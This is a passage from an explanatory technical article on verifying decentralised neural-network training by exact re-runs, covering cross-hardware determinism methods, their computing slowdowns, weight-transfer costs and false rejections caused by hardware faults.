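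If only one verifier has incompatible hardware, it loses $22.40 per stage, or $1,120 for a sample of 50 stages, so verifiers would have a strong reason to buy the hardware most others use. The network could instead match provers with verifiers who own the same type of chip, but drawing verifiers from a smaller pool makes it easier for one operator to get three of the five places.

### Making different machines agree

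The 2024 paper on optimistic verifiable training describes a way for two parties with different GPUs to get identical weights. Both calculate in higher precision than the model needs and round after each intermediate calculation. When a result is close to a rounding boundary, the trainer records whether it was rounded up or down, and the auditor rounds the same way. This worked on three types of NVIDIA GPU for an image network with 23 million parameters and a language model with 117 million.

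Gensyn, the company behind Verde, prevents the differences with a software library that makes every supported machine add numbers in the same order, round at the same points and calculate random numbers with the same formula. Donaghy and colleagues used it to train OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters, on 48 NVIDIA H100 chips over 29.5 days. An auditor can repeat any step of that run exactly on a single machine, whether an NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer. The audit program works through each chip's share of the step in turn and combines the results in the original order.

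This makes training much slower. Standard software processed 5.2 times as much text per second on the same 48 chips, and 6.8 times as much on eight chips. In the actual run, the system also hashed the model's complete state after every step, which raised the ratio on 48 chips to about 6.7. At the speed measured per chip on the eight-chip machine, a verifier with one H100 would need about 15 minutes to repeat a step, and about 25 hours to repeat the 100 steps between two published checkpoints.

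Rhyner and colleagues' method, CertiSum, makes the order of additions irrelevant. It uses a 4-bit format in which each number is a small whole number multiplied by a scale. Whole numbers add up to the same total in any order, as long as the running total never becomes too long for the chip to store exactly. CertiSum runs a quick test to find the results that are certain to meet this condition, and recomputes the rest exactly. Some kinds of calculation seldom pass the test, so CertiSum computes them exactly from the start.

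In the 200-step experiment, CertiSum produced identical weights on AMD and NVIDIA chips. Dividing the work in various ways among one, two or four AMD chips did not change the weights either. Across three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, CertiSum added 11.8 to 60.5 per cent to the time per step for larger inputs, and up to 77.3 per cent for smaller ones. This is far less than OPEN-1B's slowdown, but the AMD and NVIDIA comparison was much shorter, covering about 820,000 tokens (words or parts of words), while OPEN-1B processed 4.7 million in a single step.

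Exact repetition takes less extra computing time if the verifier has the same equipment as the prover. *DASH* (2026) reports that deterministic settings can reduce the speed of attention, a central part of language models, by up to 37.9 per cent. Newer methods have nearly eliminated this slowdown. With *FoldAttention* (2026), the time for a deterministic training step in a model with a billion parameters is within 0.5 per cent of the usual time. Developers also want repeatable runs for their own reasons. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes deterministic training routines that cause little slowdown and help its developers find the causes of sudden jumps in the loss.

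However, "the same equipment" covers more than the type of chip. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that running a trained model gave identical results when the chip, software, number format and division of the model among chips were all the same. An inspection agency could buy matching machines, but a network of strangers can't count on having them. *Hawkeye* (2026) partly gets around this by reproducing a known GPU's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor.

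Making a run reproducible can cost more than checking it, because the added cost applies to the whole run, while verifiers check only a sample. In the running example, five verifiers who check 50 stages each do $300 worth of computation. Making the $1,000 run reproducible would add about $120–$600 at CertiSum's rates for larger inputs, and at least $4,200 at OPEN-1B's. The re-runs would also cost more. Zhao and colleagues' estimate that their scheme adds a tenth or less to the cost of training includes none of these costs.

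### Sending the weights

Verifiers also need the weights for each sampled stage. In Zhao and colleagues' CIFAR experiment, each verifier received 658 MB for 50 stages, or 18 per cent of all the data generated during training. Five verifiers would together receive almost as much data as the whole run produced. With ten stages, each verifier received 382 MB, so each additional stage added about 7 MB.

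These were very small models. The paper gives a "model size" of 163 MB for CIFAR, but 1,000 checkpoints of that size would take up 163 GB. The run generated only 3.6 GB, so the checkpoints must have averaged about 3.6 MB, which is consistent with the 7 MB for the two needed at each stage.

A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 GB at two bytes per parameter. Checking 50 stages would mean sending each verifier up to 20 TB, which would take nearly two days over a connection of one gigabit per second. The optimiser's running averages would add considerably more. Checking fewer stages reduces the data in proportion, so a scheme that uses a penalty and needs only two checks would send at most 0.8 TB. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that communication is a challenge for huge models, and suggest storing the data outside the blockchain and using training methods that reduce the amount to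 send.

SEDULity's provers upload the starting weights of every stage to shared storage so anyone can check the run later. For the same model and 1,000 stages, this comes to 200 TB per run. Whenever a stage produces a block, every miner has to download the starting weights for that stage.

### From one graphics card to thousands of chips

Zhao and colleagues ran their experiments on one computer with a single consumer graphics card, so the results can't show how often honest re-runs fail on different machines. Fang and colleagues made the same objection to the 2022 attack on proof-of-learning.

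Large language models train on thousands of GPUs, which must repeatedly combine their results. Donaghy and colleagues measured how much longer this takes when the results are combined in a fixed order. Their method took 1.13 times as long as NVIDIA's standard method on two machines with eight GPUs each, and 3.5 times as long on six machines. Part of the increase arose because their method works best when the number of machines is a power of two, so these figures don't show how much slower it would be on thousands of GPUs.

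More chips also mean more hardware faults. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues report in *OpGuard* that software bugs and hardware glitches can silently corrupt large training runs and be discovered only much later. A stage with such a fault fails an exact re-run even though the prover did all the work, and a vote doesn't help because every verifier finds the same mismatch. If each chip has a one in 10 million chance of a silent error during a stage, a check of 50 stages would reject about one honest run in 200,000 with a single chip, and about one in 20 with 10,000 chips.
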